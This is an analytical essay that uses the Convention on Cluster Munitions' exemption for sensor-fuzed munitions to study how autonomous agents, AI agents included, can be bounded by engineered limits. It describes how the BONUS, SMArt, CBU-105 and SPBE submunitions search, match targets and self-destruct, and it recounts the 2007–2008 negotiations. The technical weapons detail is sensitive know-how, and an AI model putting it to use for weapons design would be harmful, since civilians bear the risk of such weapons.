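# Bounding autonomous agents with built-in technical limits: the sensor-fuzed munition exemption and what it teaches

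## Delegation, autonomy and limits built into the machine

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. In May 2008, states meeting in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans them. Sensor-fuzed munitions carry submunitions that search the ground with sensors and fire only when a reading matches a stored pattern. The treaty exempts those that have five technical features.

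The exemption rests on the idea that a machine that acts without further human decisions can be acceptable if its makers build the right limits into it. Developers now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step human direction. Weapons have a longer record, which includes counts of the remnants they leave on the ground.

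### Handing over a decision

Delegating a decision means letting someone or something else make it later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this from splitting a job into parts, because the delegate also receives authority to act and someone has to answer for the result.

People usually delegate because the agent will have better information. The person who delegates, whom economists call the principal, has to set the terms before learning the facts that the agent will see. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm entering a new market. The local manager knows better than headquarters how much to invest, but also wants to build an empire. Headquarters loses the benefit of the manager's knowledge if it dictates the investment, but pays for investments it did not want if it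 leaves the manager free to choose.

In their model, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, which only the agent observes. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and θ. Suppose the principal has no idea which values of θ are likely and judges every rule by its worst case. If b is at most 1/2, no fixed set of permitted actions beats letting the agent choose freely, which has a worst-case loss of b². If b is larger, none beats permitting only the action 1/2, which has a worst-case loss of 1/4. (Varying the limits at random does better, cutting the worst case from 1/4 to 3/16 in an example where b = 1/2, but that is hardly an option for a weapon.) Earlier work assumed that the principal does know how likely different values of θ are, and there a permitted range between the two extremes is often best.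 So a moderate limit is most useful to someone who knows the conditions in which the agent will act.

A munition has no interests of its own, so its bias, if the word fits, is the gap between what its user wants to hit and what its sensors respond to. Richard Moyes describes the source of this gap in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a person decides that force should fall at a certain place and time because the target is there. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". With a mine or a sensor-fuzed munition, the person decides only what kind of thing to strike and within what bounds of space and time, so the force is applied to a "what".

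A weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target, and this profile never matches the intended targets perfectly. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when more than about 10 kg presses on it, so either a farmer or a soldier can trigger it. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kg, so fewer things set it off. A weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines may work as its user intends where the only vehicles are enemy armour, but cause serious civilian harm where military and civilian traffic mix. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), classes both mines and sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons because the user neither chooses nor is likely to know exactly what will trigger a strike.

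### Instructions, supervision and engineered limits

People can bound such an agent by giving it instructions, by supervising it so they can step in, or by building an engineered limit into the agent or its surroundings. An engineered limit, such as a fence or a battery that runs out, holds whether or not the agent follows instructions.

Workplace safety has long used a similar distinction. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, above administrative ones, such as training and job rotation. Administrative controls take constant effort from workers and their supervisors, while engineering controls need little human involvement. The best engineering controls are part of the original design and stop users from tampering with them. The ranking is a general guide for workplaces and does not show that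 any particular limit on a weapon will hold. It also places removing the hazard altogether above engineering controls. The Convention combines these two approaches, with states giving up most cluster munitions outright and relying on engineering for the few they exempted.

Instructions work only as far as the agent understands and follows them. A submunition can do neither, so instructions for weapons of this sort can be given only to the crew. Supervision needs a person with enough time and information to intervene. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons currently in military use have a human operator who watches in real time and can cancel an attack, as with the defensive guns that protect ships against missiles. But one person can oversee only so many agents before fatigue and mistakes set in, a problem that Tomašev and colleagues discuss under the management term "span of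 control". A right to overrule may also give a person little control in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI decision support a distinction from agency theory between formal authority, which lies with whoever holds the decision right, and real authority, which lies with whoever controls the information.

Sensor-fuzed munitions leave almost no room for either method once a crew has fired them. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes them as "fire-and-forget" weapons, whose submunitions select and engage targets by themselves within given parameters after release. From then on, their behaviour depends on the engineered limits.

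Four such limits matter for both weapons and software, and payment cards offer an everyday example of each. The US General Services Administration, which runs a card programme for federal agencies, describes several restricted cards and accounts in *Purchase Card/Account Use and Payment Solutions*. One is a single-use account number, good for one payment up to the approved amount. This limits scope, the area, systems or number of actions within which an agent can act. The number can carry an expiry date, which limits duration, the time between an agent's activation and the end of its ability to act. The agency can block whole categories of merchant, so that a card works at a stationer's but not at a jeweller's, for example. This limits the target class, the kinds of object an agent may act on.

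The fourth limit is self-deactivation, the automatic loss of the ability to function. A declining-balance card stops working once its balance is spent, but the issuer can reload it, whereas the Convention requires a self-deactivating munition to irreversibly exhaust an essential component, such as its battery. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is time-limited permission to use a system, a form of delegation that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) covers.

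None of these card limits depends on the employee's honesty or on a manager reading every receipt. But the block checks only the merchant's category code, not the purchase itself. Even when every limit works as designed, an employee can buy something useless from an approved shop, for less than the maximum and before the expiry date. The category code is a proxy criterion, a measurable feature that stands in for the harm a rule-maker wants to prevent, and it works only as well as it corresponds to that harm.

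### Cluster munitions and the two harms

The container of a cluster munition can be a bomb, shell, rocket or missile. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), gives the American Rockeye bomb as an example. The Rockeye holds 247 submunitions of 600 grams each and spreads them over about 4,800 square metres. A single salvo of twelve artillery rockets can deliver 7,728 submunitions. Armies value this wide coverage because it lets them hit moving or scattered targets with few sorties or shots when they do not know the targets' exact positions. In Moyes's terms, the commander still applies force to a "where and when", but the "where" is an area the size of a field.

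Many submunitions fail to explode. A submunition that remains unexploded after its carrier releases or delivers it is a dud, and the failure rate is the share that become duds, though sources differ in what they count. Duds can be partly or fully armed, damaged and highly unpredictable. The GICHD notes that in some cases people moved a dud several times before it exploded.

In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a 2014 introductory note for the United Nations, the New Zealand military judge Riordan traces the humanitarian case for a ban to two properties of the weapon. It affects a whole area, harming soldiers and civilians alike, and it leaves behind large numbers of duds, which go on killing civilians long after the attack. The treaty's preamble covers both, referring to casualties when the munitions are used and when they fail to function.

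The GICHD illustrates the first harm with a 1999 strike on the market in Grozny, which killed 137 people. Defenders of the weapons answer that an army can use them lawfully where only combatants are present. Riordan grants that this is possible but points out that civilians are almost always present in modern conflicts.

The second harm dates from the weapon's first significant use. In the Second World War, German aircraft dropped about 1,000 submunitions on the English port of Grimsby, and almost as many people died afterwards while collecting or moving duds as died in the raid itself. In Laos, the extreme case, estimates put the number of submunitions dropped at more than 260 million. The national clearance programme assumes that 30 per cent failed, which would leave roughly 78 million duds. They were still causing casualties regularly when the GICHD wrote, some 40 years after the bombing.

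The two harms can be compared within one campaign in Kosovo, where Allied forces dropped more than 240,000 submunitions in May and June 1999. The GICHD reports at least 75 civilian deaths and injuries at the time of use and more than 150 casualties after the conflict. Children suffered heavily from the duds. A 2001 Red Cross study found that people killed or injured by submunitions in Kosovo were 4.9 times as likely to be under 14 as those killed or injured by anti-personnel mines.

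The four limits help to separate the causes of the two harms. The first harm occurs because an ordinary submunition has no target class, exploding on whatever it strikes, and its scope is the whole area over which the submunitions scatter. The second occurs because there is no limit on duration. A working submunition exists for a few seconds after release, but a dud that cannot deactivate itself can remain dangerous for decades.

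The treaty has not ended either harm. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munition attacks and remnants killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, among the highest annual totals on record. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the casualties whose status is known. The Convention has 112 states parties and 12 other signatories. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by a state party since 2008, but Russia, Ukraine and Iran, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty. *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), counts at least 27 countries that still have remnants on their territory.

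### What sensor-fuzed munitions changed

Most sensor-fuzed munitions are designed to destroy armoured vehicles. The carrier releases several submunitions over an area, and each searches for one vehicle. A parachute or small wing slows its fall while its sensors scan the ground in a narrowing spiral. If a reading matches the target profile, the warhead fires a metal slug down at the vehicle's thinner top armour. If nothing matches, the warhead does not fire at a target, and most models have a self-destruction mechanism, an automatic device in addition to the main fuze, that is meant to destroy the submunition. Jenzen-Jones regards this ability to hold fire as the critical difference from older submunitions, which saturate an area whatever is in it.

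In principle, these weapons address both harms by confining the effect to a single vehicle instead of a field and by limiting how long the submunition stays active. But a civilian lorry can fit the target profile. Jenzen-Jones and the GICHD both warn that the weapons have a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which Jenzen-Jones attributes to the older models still in service.

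The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) placed the exemption in Article 2(2)(c). The exemption opens by stating its purpose, which is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". It then requires five features, which concern the number of submunitions, their weight, their ability to engage a single target, and their electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation. These requirements cover the weapon's design and equipment but don't set a maximum failure rate or a standard for distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones.

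This makes the exemption an unusually clean test case, because States could not rely on instructions or supervision, neither of which reaches a submunition in the air. They had to decide which technical features make a machine's choice of target tolerable, and they had little experience to go on. A year after the treaty's adoption, the GICHD believed that sensor-fuzed submunitions had been used in combat only once, in Iraq in 2003. Riordan considers it clear that the exempted weapons do not produce the effects and risks the treaty addresses. That may be right, but the grounds given are design features, and many cluster munitions have not performed in the field as their makers predicted.

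Evidence is needed on whether the limits hold in use and whether the agent is acceptable if they do. Trials, field surveys and reports from wars provide direct evidence on the first question, such as whether a self-destruction mechanism still works after years in storage or a battery runs down when it should. But even if every engineered limit works, and a submunition finds a single vehicle, destroys it and leaves no dud behind, the vehicle can turn out to be full of civilians. Whether the strike was tolerable would then depend on what the commander knew about the area, and on how far anyone may rely on a target profile in place of a decision about that particular vehicle.

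## How a sensor-fuzed munition is limited, and which weapons meet the treaty's criteria

Manufacturers' briefings and data sheets describe what a sensor-fuzed submunition does from release to the end of its life, sometimes second by second. These documents are meant to sell weapons, so their performance claims call for caution, but they are a good guide to the limits the engineers meant to build in. The most detailed ones cover the 155 BONUS, an artillery shell from BAE Systems Bofors of Sweden and Nexter Munitions of France.

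### Searching the ground

A gun fires BONUS like any other 155 mm shell, to a range of up to 35 km. Between 800 and 2,200 metres above the target area, the shell ejects two cylinders, which slow the submunitions inside, reduce their spin and release them. Each submunition then unfolds its wings and falls at 45 metres per second, turning 15 times a second.

The submunition starts its search 175 metres above the ground, according to Gerhardsson's *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (2002). Its sensor points 30 degrees away from the axis of spin, so the spot it views traces a ring on the ground as the submunition spins. At 175 metres, the ring has a radius of about 101 metres (175 × tan 30°) and encloses roughly 32,000 square metres, which matches the search area in the maker's data sheet, BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017). The submunition drops three metres with each turn, so each ring lies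 about 1.7 metres inside the last, too narrow a gap to hide a tank or a lorry. The whole search takes less than four seconds.

This geometry limits the submunition's sensor to the area within the widest ring, and its single warhead can fire only once. But the ring's location depends on where the shell opens and how the submunition drifts.

Other sensor-fuzed munitions work in much the same way. The German SMArt 155, a joint product of Diehl and Rheinmetall, also releases two submunitions, which descend on parachutes instead of wings. *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions*, a Diehl briefing (Wich, 2008), gives a starting height of 150 metres and a search area of about 35,000 square metres, a circle with a radius of about 106 metres. The American SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) shell carries two submunitions on parachutes, and their sensors also point 30 degrees off the vertical. Russia's SPBE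 submunitions spin under parachutes too, and an aircraft bomb or a rocket can carry them.

A single BONUS submunition searches nearly seven times as much ground as a whole Rockeye cluster bomb covers, but the two areas mean different things, as Dullum (2008) explains in *Cluster weapons*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The "footprint" of an ordinary cluster weapon is the area over which its bomblets land. For a sensor-fuzed weapon, it is the area within which the weapon could destroy a target. Each warhead can attack only one target and has almost no effect if it finds none. For this reason, Dullum does not count sensor-fuzed weapons as cluster weapons, although he accepts that they may be in a strict technical sense.

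So the weapon compensates for its large search area by doing very little inside it. The safety of any civilian vehicle within those 32,000 square metres depends on the target profile.

### Matching the target profile

The original BONUS used infrared sensors at several wavelengths to pick out vehicles by their heat. The Mark II adds a laser that measures an object's shape, and both readings have to match the target profile. Jenzen-Jones explains that an object does not count as a target if it is too high, too low or too wide, or if its infrared signature falls outside the profile. SMArt combines infrared with two kinds of millimetre-wave sensor, one that sends out a radar signal and one that only receives natural radiation. Combining different kinds of sensor makes the match more precise, since an object that resembles a tank in infrared may not resemble one on radar.

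This step supplies the target class, and its reliability depends on the confidence threshold the designers set. According to the GICHD, the fuze stays armed if the sensors reach a high enough level of confidence; otherwise, the submunition destroys itself at a given height. A stricter threshold reduces attacks on objects that only resemble tanks, but it also lets more tanks escape.

Gerhardsson reports on the early BONUS's qualification test, which covered 25 submunitions with targets inside the search area. Nineteen detected a target and 16 hit it. Three found nothing and destroyed themselves on reaching the ground. The other three, about one in eight of the total, gave false alarms. They presumably fired at something else, because the warhead goes off immediately on detection. The makers had predicted four false alarms using simulation, so they expected some wrong shots. The test was small,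 and this early version lacked the laser profile sensor, which BAE Systems now credits with separating "combat-worthy targets from false targets". Still, the test shows that a submunition can strike an object outside its target class even when every part is working.

The submunition also does not compare possible targets. SMArt, like BONUS, fires the first time its sensor passes over a matching object. The sensor searches from the outside inwards, so a submunition would fire at a matching lorry 80 metres from the centre before its sensor reached a tank at 40 metres.

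Armies have their own reasons to want a selective profile, because the shells are expensive. A 2002 American memo priced a BONUS shell at $25,000 to $35,000 and a SADARM or SMArt shell at $50,000 to $60,000. Jenzen-Jones notes that the matching process helps to save these munitions for the most valuable targets, mainly tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. This interest protects civilians only as long as the user wants to hit armour, since someone who wants to hit supply lorries will want a broader profile.

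### Self-destruction and the battery

A submunition that finds no matching target must destroy itself. BONUS does so when a timer runs out or when it hits the ground. SMArt measures its height with radar and destroys itself at a set altitude. Each weapon is therefore active only during its descent and perhaps for a short time afterwards.

Self-destruction protects people from duds in later years, but the explosion may put someone at risk in the seconds after release. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still forms its armour-piercing slug when it self-destructs without a target, and where the slug goes if the warhead is not facing the target area. Neither question has a settled answer in the published descriptions.

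If self-destruction fails, the battery is the last limit. Most designs use a reserve battery, which supplies power only once the submunition has left its carrier and runs down soon afterwards. Some also short-circuit the battery on impact. Without power, the electronic fuze cannot set off the warhead. An early battery failure could disable an electronic self-destruct mechanism, but it would also leave the fuze without power, so this limit tends to fail in the safer direction.

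The two accounts of SMArt differ on what happens when the battery runs out. Wich lists battery burn-out as a second trigger for self-destruction, while Jenzen-Jones describes it as a way of deactivating the submunition if self-destruction has failed. Both may be right, if the falling voltage first triggers the warhead and then, should that fail, leaves it without power. The difference matters to anyone who later finds the submunition, because one that has only deactivated is intact and full of explosive rather than in fragments. According to the GICHD, a flat battery reduces the chance that an accidental knock will set the munition off, but does not make it safe.

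### The CBU-105 and its Skeets

The American CBU-105, an aircraft bomb from Textron Systems, does the same job in more steps. The bomb opens and releases ten BLU-108 canisters, each carrying four puck-shaped warheads called Skeets. Each canister descends on a parachute, releases the parachute, and fires a small rocket that makes the canister spin and climb. It then throws out its Skeets, which fly outwards for about 125 metres, according to FlightGlobal's *Textron's sensor fuzed smart submunition will detect and attack multiple targets*. Each Skeet scans the ground below its path with infrared and laser sensors.

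The scope therefore consists of 40 separate searches. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998), the US Air Force officer in charge of the programme gave the total area as about 500 by 1,200 feet, or roughly 56,000 square metres. The Air Force was already testing a version that would release the Skeets from higher and cover 600 by 1,800 feet, nearly twice the area.

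A Skeet that detects no target destroys itself eight seconds after launch or at a height of about 15 metres. If neither mechanism works, a battery time-out is meant to make it "inert within minutes" of reaching the ground, in Textron's words. Aviation Week's *Textron adds triple-redundant self-destruct systems to Sensor Fuzed Weapon* reports that the company added a third self-destruct mechanism because of growing concern about unexploded ordnance.

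As a further safeguard, a Skeet cannot arm unless its canister goes through the right sequence and spins at the right rate. If a canister fails and crashes intact, its four Skeets remain unarmed. They are still unexploded ordnance, but they are less likely to go off than duds that failed after arming.

### The five criteria

The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions adopted defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" that each weigh less than 20 kg. It then removes several types from the definition, including munitions that release smoke or flares and those exclusively for air defence. Article 2(2)(c) also removes any munition that has all of the following characteristics:

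1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Under the treaty's definitions, self-destruction "secures the destruction of the munition into which it is incorporated", while self-deactivation only makes the munition inoperable. Since the exemption specifies electronic mechanisms, a submunition with only a pyrotechnic self-destruct device does not qualify.

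Most of the criteria correspond to some part of how BONUS or SMArt works. The cap on the number of submunitions limits scope by limiting how many times one munition can strike. The single-target requirement concerns both scope and target class. Self-destruction limits duration, and self-deactivation is the backup if self-destruction fails.

The weight criterion, by contrast, does not limit what a submunition does after release. It is a proxy, and some critics regard both the required weight and the permitted number of submunitions as arbitrary.

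The treaty also does not narrow the term "target object", which could mean a tank, a bus or a person. It sets no deadline for a submunition to self-destruct or for its battery to run out, so one that stayed active for a week could satisfy the same wording as a BONUS submunition, which searches for less than four seconds. None of the weapons described here stays active for anything like a week, but that is their makers' choice and not a treaty requirement.

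### Five weapons against the criteria

Jenzen-Jones turned the definition into nine yes-or-no questions. The first four establish that a weapon releases explosive submunitions and does not belong to another excluded type, such as smoke or air-defence munitions. The answers to these four are the same for all five weapons in the study, so the outcome depends on the exemption's criteria.

| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Single target | Electronic self-destruction | Electronic self-deactivation | Exempt |
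|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 BONUS (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SADARM (US) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RBK-500 bomb with SPBE-D (Russia) | **15** | 17.3 kg | Yes | Yes | Reported, unconfirmed | No |
| CBU-105 (US) | **40** | **3.4 kg** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three artillery shells in the study easily meet the treaty's criteria. A 155 mm shell only has room for about two fairly heavy submunitions, so the limits on number and weight don't constrain its designers. Aircraft bombs have more space, and both of those in the study fail to meet the criteria.

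Each Skeet in the CBU-105 is 600 grams below the treaty's weight threshold. Some American proposals involved dropping a single BLU-108 canister without the rest of the bomb. With only four Skeets, the canister would meet the limit on number but still fail because of their weight. Jenzen-Jones concludes that it would be lawful under the treaty if its Skeets weighed more than 4 kg. A heavier casing would be enough, even if the sensors, the warhead and the chance of a dud stayed the same.

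The result also depends on which objects count as submunitions. Textron does not count the Skeets. If only the canisters counted, the bomb would release ten objects of 29 kg each, too heavy for the bomb to meet the treaty's definition of a cluster munition. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading because the bomb releases the Skeets and they work by detonating an explosive charge, which is how the treaty defines an explosive submunition. His objection seems right, since otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the ban by packing small bomblets into large containers.

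The CBU-105's "yes" for the single-target criterion is open to doubt. Newer Skeets fire a central slug surrounded by sixteen smaller ones, which the makers added to improve the effect on unarmoured vehicles and people near the main target. Jenzen-Jones accepts that each Skeet is *designed* to engage one object, but observes that it may hit several. Restricting what the sensor selects therefore does not fully control what the warhead damages.

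Whether the treaty bans a weapon that uses Russia's SPBE-D submunition can depend on how many it carries. An RBK-500 bomb holds fifteen, so it is banned. The 9M55K1 rocket carries five, with the same sensors and warhead, and Jenzen-Jones considers it exempt. Likewise, BONUS is exempt, but an aircraft bomb carrying ten of its submunitions would be banned. The number has some connection with harm, because five submunitions can make fewer wrong strikes and leave fewer duds than fifteen.

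However, the rocket is exempt only if the SPBE-D has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which Jenzen-Jones could not confirm. The developer describes an electronic safe-and-disarm function for the latest variant, the SPBE-K. The classification does not bind Russia, which has not joined the treaty, but it would bind any member state that wanted to buy the rocket.

### What the criteria leave out

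All five criteria concern how the munition is built, not how accurately it reaches the target area. The CBU-105 has a tail kit that steers the bomb before it opens. *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 2004 US Defense Department test report, describes the kit as a way to improve accuracy from medium and high altitude, where wind can carry an unguided bomb off course. Half of the bombs should open within about 26 metres of the intended point. Jenzen-Jones calls the CBU-105 the most precisely delivered of the five weapons, but it is one of the two that the treaty bans. The three that the treaty does not ban, BONUS, SMArt and SADARM, are unguided shells.

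Accuracy matters a great deal for this kind of weapon because the submunition's limits are not tied to a particular place on the ground. If a shell opens 300 metres from where the crew intended, the submunition still searches a circle with a radius of about 100 metres, fires at one object at most and destroys itself if it finds nothing. All the engineered limits have worked, but the circle contains none of the ground the commander assessed and may contain a main road.

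The cap on number also applies to each munition, not to each attack. In Gerhardsson's simulations for a sand desert, an even chance of destroying 30 per cent of a target group required six to twelve BONUS shells, depending on the targets and the time of day, which means up to 24 submunitions in one attack. Jenzen-Jones points out that a low limit per munition may lead armies to fire more munitions, creating more chances for inaccurate delivery or crew error. Dullum expects the high price and efficiency of sensor-fuzed weapons to keep the numbers down. This is plausible, but the restraint is economic and would weaken if the weapons got cheaper.

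The exemption also sets no maximum failure rate. A submunition must be "equipped with" the two safety features, but a state does not have to show how often they work. SADARM, for example, meets every criterion, even though the US Army stopped buying it in fiscal year 2000, largely because of cost and problems with the submunition's reliability. An unreliable weapon may miss its targets rather than leave dangerous duds, so this does not prove that SADARM left many duds behind.

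The United States for a time planned to regulate performance instead of design, restricting its forces to cluster munitions with a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, counted after arming. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the CBU-105 met this standard, which the Defense Department later abandoned. The same bomb failed the treaty's design criteria. A performance rule addresses harm more directly, but it depends on reliable testing, and field evidence contradicts at least one claim, by an American user, that the CBU-105 had a "zero dud rate". Anyone can check compliance with a design rule by counting and weighing the submunitions and inspecting their electronics.

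The Convention also requires its members to clear cluster munition remnants, which it defines by reference to cluster munitions. Because an exempt weapon is not a cluster munition, the treaty's wording does not require members to clear any duds the weapon leaves. A separate protocol on explosive remnants of war, in force since 2006, deals with unexploded ordnance more generally.

The most serious omission may be that the criteria do not require a weapon to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Newer sensors do this better than older ones. BONUS, according to its data sheet, is for armoured vehicles, which look different from most civilian traffic. The Skeet's intended targets range from battle tanks to soft-skinned vehicles. An army lorry and a commercial lorry can have the same shape, size and engine, so even a perfect match between the sensor reading and the target profile would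 not protect the civilian driver.

Technical improvements do not always narrow the target class. The upgrade that the US Air Force began in 1996 gave the Skeet a laser to measure an object's height, but also made its infrared sensor better at finding cooler targets and its warhead more effective against softer ones. The latest SPBE submunitions can work with an electronic friend-or-foe system. This helps protect the owner's vehicles but not civilian lorries, which do not carry the equipment that would identify them as friendly.

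The target profile can also change after manufacture. Wich's briefing promotes a guided rocket with four SMArt submunitions and lists as an advantage that users can load new software and algorithms in a depot or on the launcher. Such an update could make the weapon more selective or extend it to additional kinds of vehicle. Its legal status would stay the same, because the update would not change the number of submunitions, their weight or their safety mechanisms, and each would still engage a single target object.

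## How the exemption was negotiated, 2007–2008

In February 2007, the states that later agreed the exemption promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a test based on a weapon's effects on people. Fifteen months later they adopted a list of design features instead, including the number and weight of submunitions. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives a detailed account of the change. John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat, attended the talks and drew on more than 90 interviews. Norway led the process and paid for the book, so his judgements on Norwegian motives need some care, but the conference's own records cover the most important debate.

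### An undefined promise

Governments had discussed cluster munitions for more than 25 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, but had not agreed to negotiate specific rules. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo to begin talks outside the convention. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil stayed away from these talks, which became known as the Oslo Process.

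Forty-nine governments came to the first conference, and they disagreed about which cluster munitions to ban. Norway's invitation referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. The draft declaration left out "those", and Britain and some other European states worried that the phrase could then cover every cluster munition. Germany wanted the declaration to include a definition. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat steering the conference, deliberately kept the phrase vague so that governments hoping for a total ban and governments hoping to keep their newest weapons could endorse the same text. All the governments except Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed it.

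At an ICRC expert meeting in Montreux in April 2007, Germany presented a draft protocol to the 1980 treaty. The protocol would have banned "unreliable" and "inaccurate" cluster munitions and allowed the rest for ten years, while armies replaced them with what Germany called Sensor Fuzed Area Munitions. The draft defined a reliable weapon as one with a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, and an accurate weapon as one "effective only within a pre-defined target area", but it did not define the area.

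Borrie thinks many states and campaigners would have welcomed this plan two years earlier. By 2007 they wanted more. Critics attacked its reliance on a failure rate that nobody could verify, and some governments pointed out that they might be unable to obtain or afford the new technology. Still, the German plan already treated sensor-fuzed munitions as the final treaty would, as the acceptable successor to the weapons states were giving up. The first draft of the Oslo Process treaty, for a conference in Lima that May, also exempted little except certain sensor-fuzed weapons.

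Germany proposed sorting cluster munitions into good and bad types and banning the bad ones. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an international alliance of campaign groups, wanted states to ban the whole category and make anyone who wanted a weapon left out justify the exclusion. The draft for the Vienna conference in December 2007 followed the Coalition's approach. It defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following" above three lettered lines that contained only dots.

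At the Vienna conference, France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain argued that accuracy and reliability should decide which weapons filled those lines. They cited the ICRC, which had long called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC's delegation objected that those words described what was wrong with the vast majority of existing cluster munitions and were not criteria for exempting some of them. Delegates also heard the results of a field study of the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device, which badly weakened the case for accepting weapons only because they could self-destruct.

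In his later doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), Borrie calls the Vienna method "define-and-ban" and credits it with helping states to agree. But he finds that states reached a shared view of "unacceptable harm" only late in the process, which means they built the exemption before settling what harm it was supposed to prevent.

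### Two camps

About 15 governments, mainly military allies of the United States, coordinated their positions under the name "Like-minded", but their aims differed. Britain wanted to keep its M85s and a helicopter rocket that carries M73 submunitions. Switzerland had M85s too, and Slovakia made a submunition with a mechanical self-destruct device. Germany and France wanted to protect sensor-fuzed shells. Australia and Canada neither stockpiled nor used cluster munitions, but worried about the legal position of their troops when they fought alongside American forces that used them.

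Diplomats called the opposing camp the "tee-total" states because they rejected exclusions for any explosive submunition. The camp included most African, Latin American and Caribbean states, as well as Lebanon, Laos, Indonesia and others. Some of the Like-minded states thought that countries without the weapons had neither the expertise nor the standing to decide the weapons' future. But Laos and Lebanon had a different claim to standing, because they had unexploded submunitions in their fields.

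According to Borrie, developing countries in effect opposed exclusions by default unless they had cluster munitions. Those without the weapons gave up nothing by opposing exclusions, while the Like-minded tended to propose exclusions that fitted weapons they already owned. This is a reason to judge both camps' arguments on their merits rather than by the speakers' sincerity.

At Wellington in February 2008, the Like-minded states tried to add their exclusions to the draft. Britain proposed one for "direct fire" weapons, arguing that its helicopter rockets fly in a flat line instead of an arc. Campaigners responded by distinguishing exclusions, for weapons that release submunitions but do not have the effects of a cluster munition, from exceptions, for weapons that do have those effects but that their owners want to keep. A rocket's flat path indicates little about where its submunitions land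 or how many fail, so the British proposal looked like an exception.

Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the conference, refused to change the draft before formal negotiations began. A delegation representing about 30 developing and affected countries urged him to hold firm. He attached the competing proposals as a separate compendium and left the final conference in Dublin to decide what to write in paragraph (c).

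Norway was one of the few governments running the process, but it did not share the "tee-total" view that all weapons with submunitions should be banned. In Wellington, its delegates surprised some of the tee-total states by saying that they had never held that view.

### A scientist's idea about weight

The weight criterion came from Ove Dullum, the Norwegian defence scientist whose study of cluster weapons appeared the same year. His work on the M85 had led him to look for a simpler definition that would close loopholes but still allow weapons that did not cause the same humanitarian problems. He mentioned a weight threshold in a presentation at Wellington.

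French military advisers in the audience saw a use for it. France had a runway-attack weapon called APACHE, which the draft treaty would have banned. An exclusion for heavy submunitions would have helped APACHE, while one for munitions that pick out individual vehicles would hardly have helped. France and Norway also wanted to keep sensor-fuzed munitions such as BONUS legal. A French review had concluded that most of the country's cluster munitions were of limited use and that BONUS could fill at least part of the gap if France gave them up. French defence officials began quiet talks with Norwegian experts, including the charity Norwegian People's Aid, and the two governments later met in Paris.

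Norway put forward the result in Dublin on 21 May 2008. It proposed three weight bands:

- A weapon with submunitions of more than 20 kg each would fall outside the treaty.
- A weapon with submunitions of 5 to 20 kg would be legal only if they engaged single targets, destroyed themselves and deactivated themselves.
- A weapon with submunitions of less than 5 kg would be illegal, whatever other features it had.

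The lower weight threshold narrows the exemption, because a submunition below it cannot qualify whatever electronics it has, while the upper one narrows the ban. A submunition of 25 kg needs no self-destruct mechanism, limited battery life or ability to detect a target, because a munition that releases submunitions that heavy does not count as a cluster munition. Both thresholds survived into the final treaty. The upper one benefited APACHE, but public arguments for the weight criterion focused on the lower one.

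### MacKay's draft

Delegates from 107 states negotiated in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. The conference president, Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, asked MacKay to find agreement on the definition of a cluster munition.

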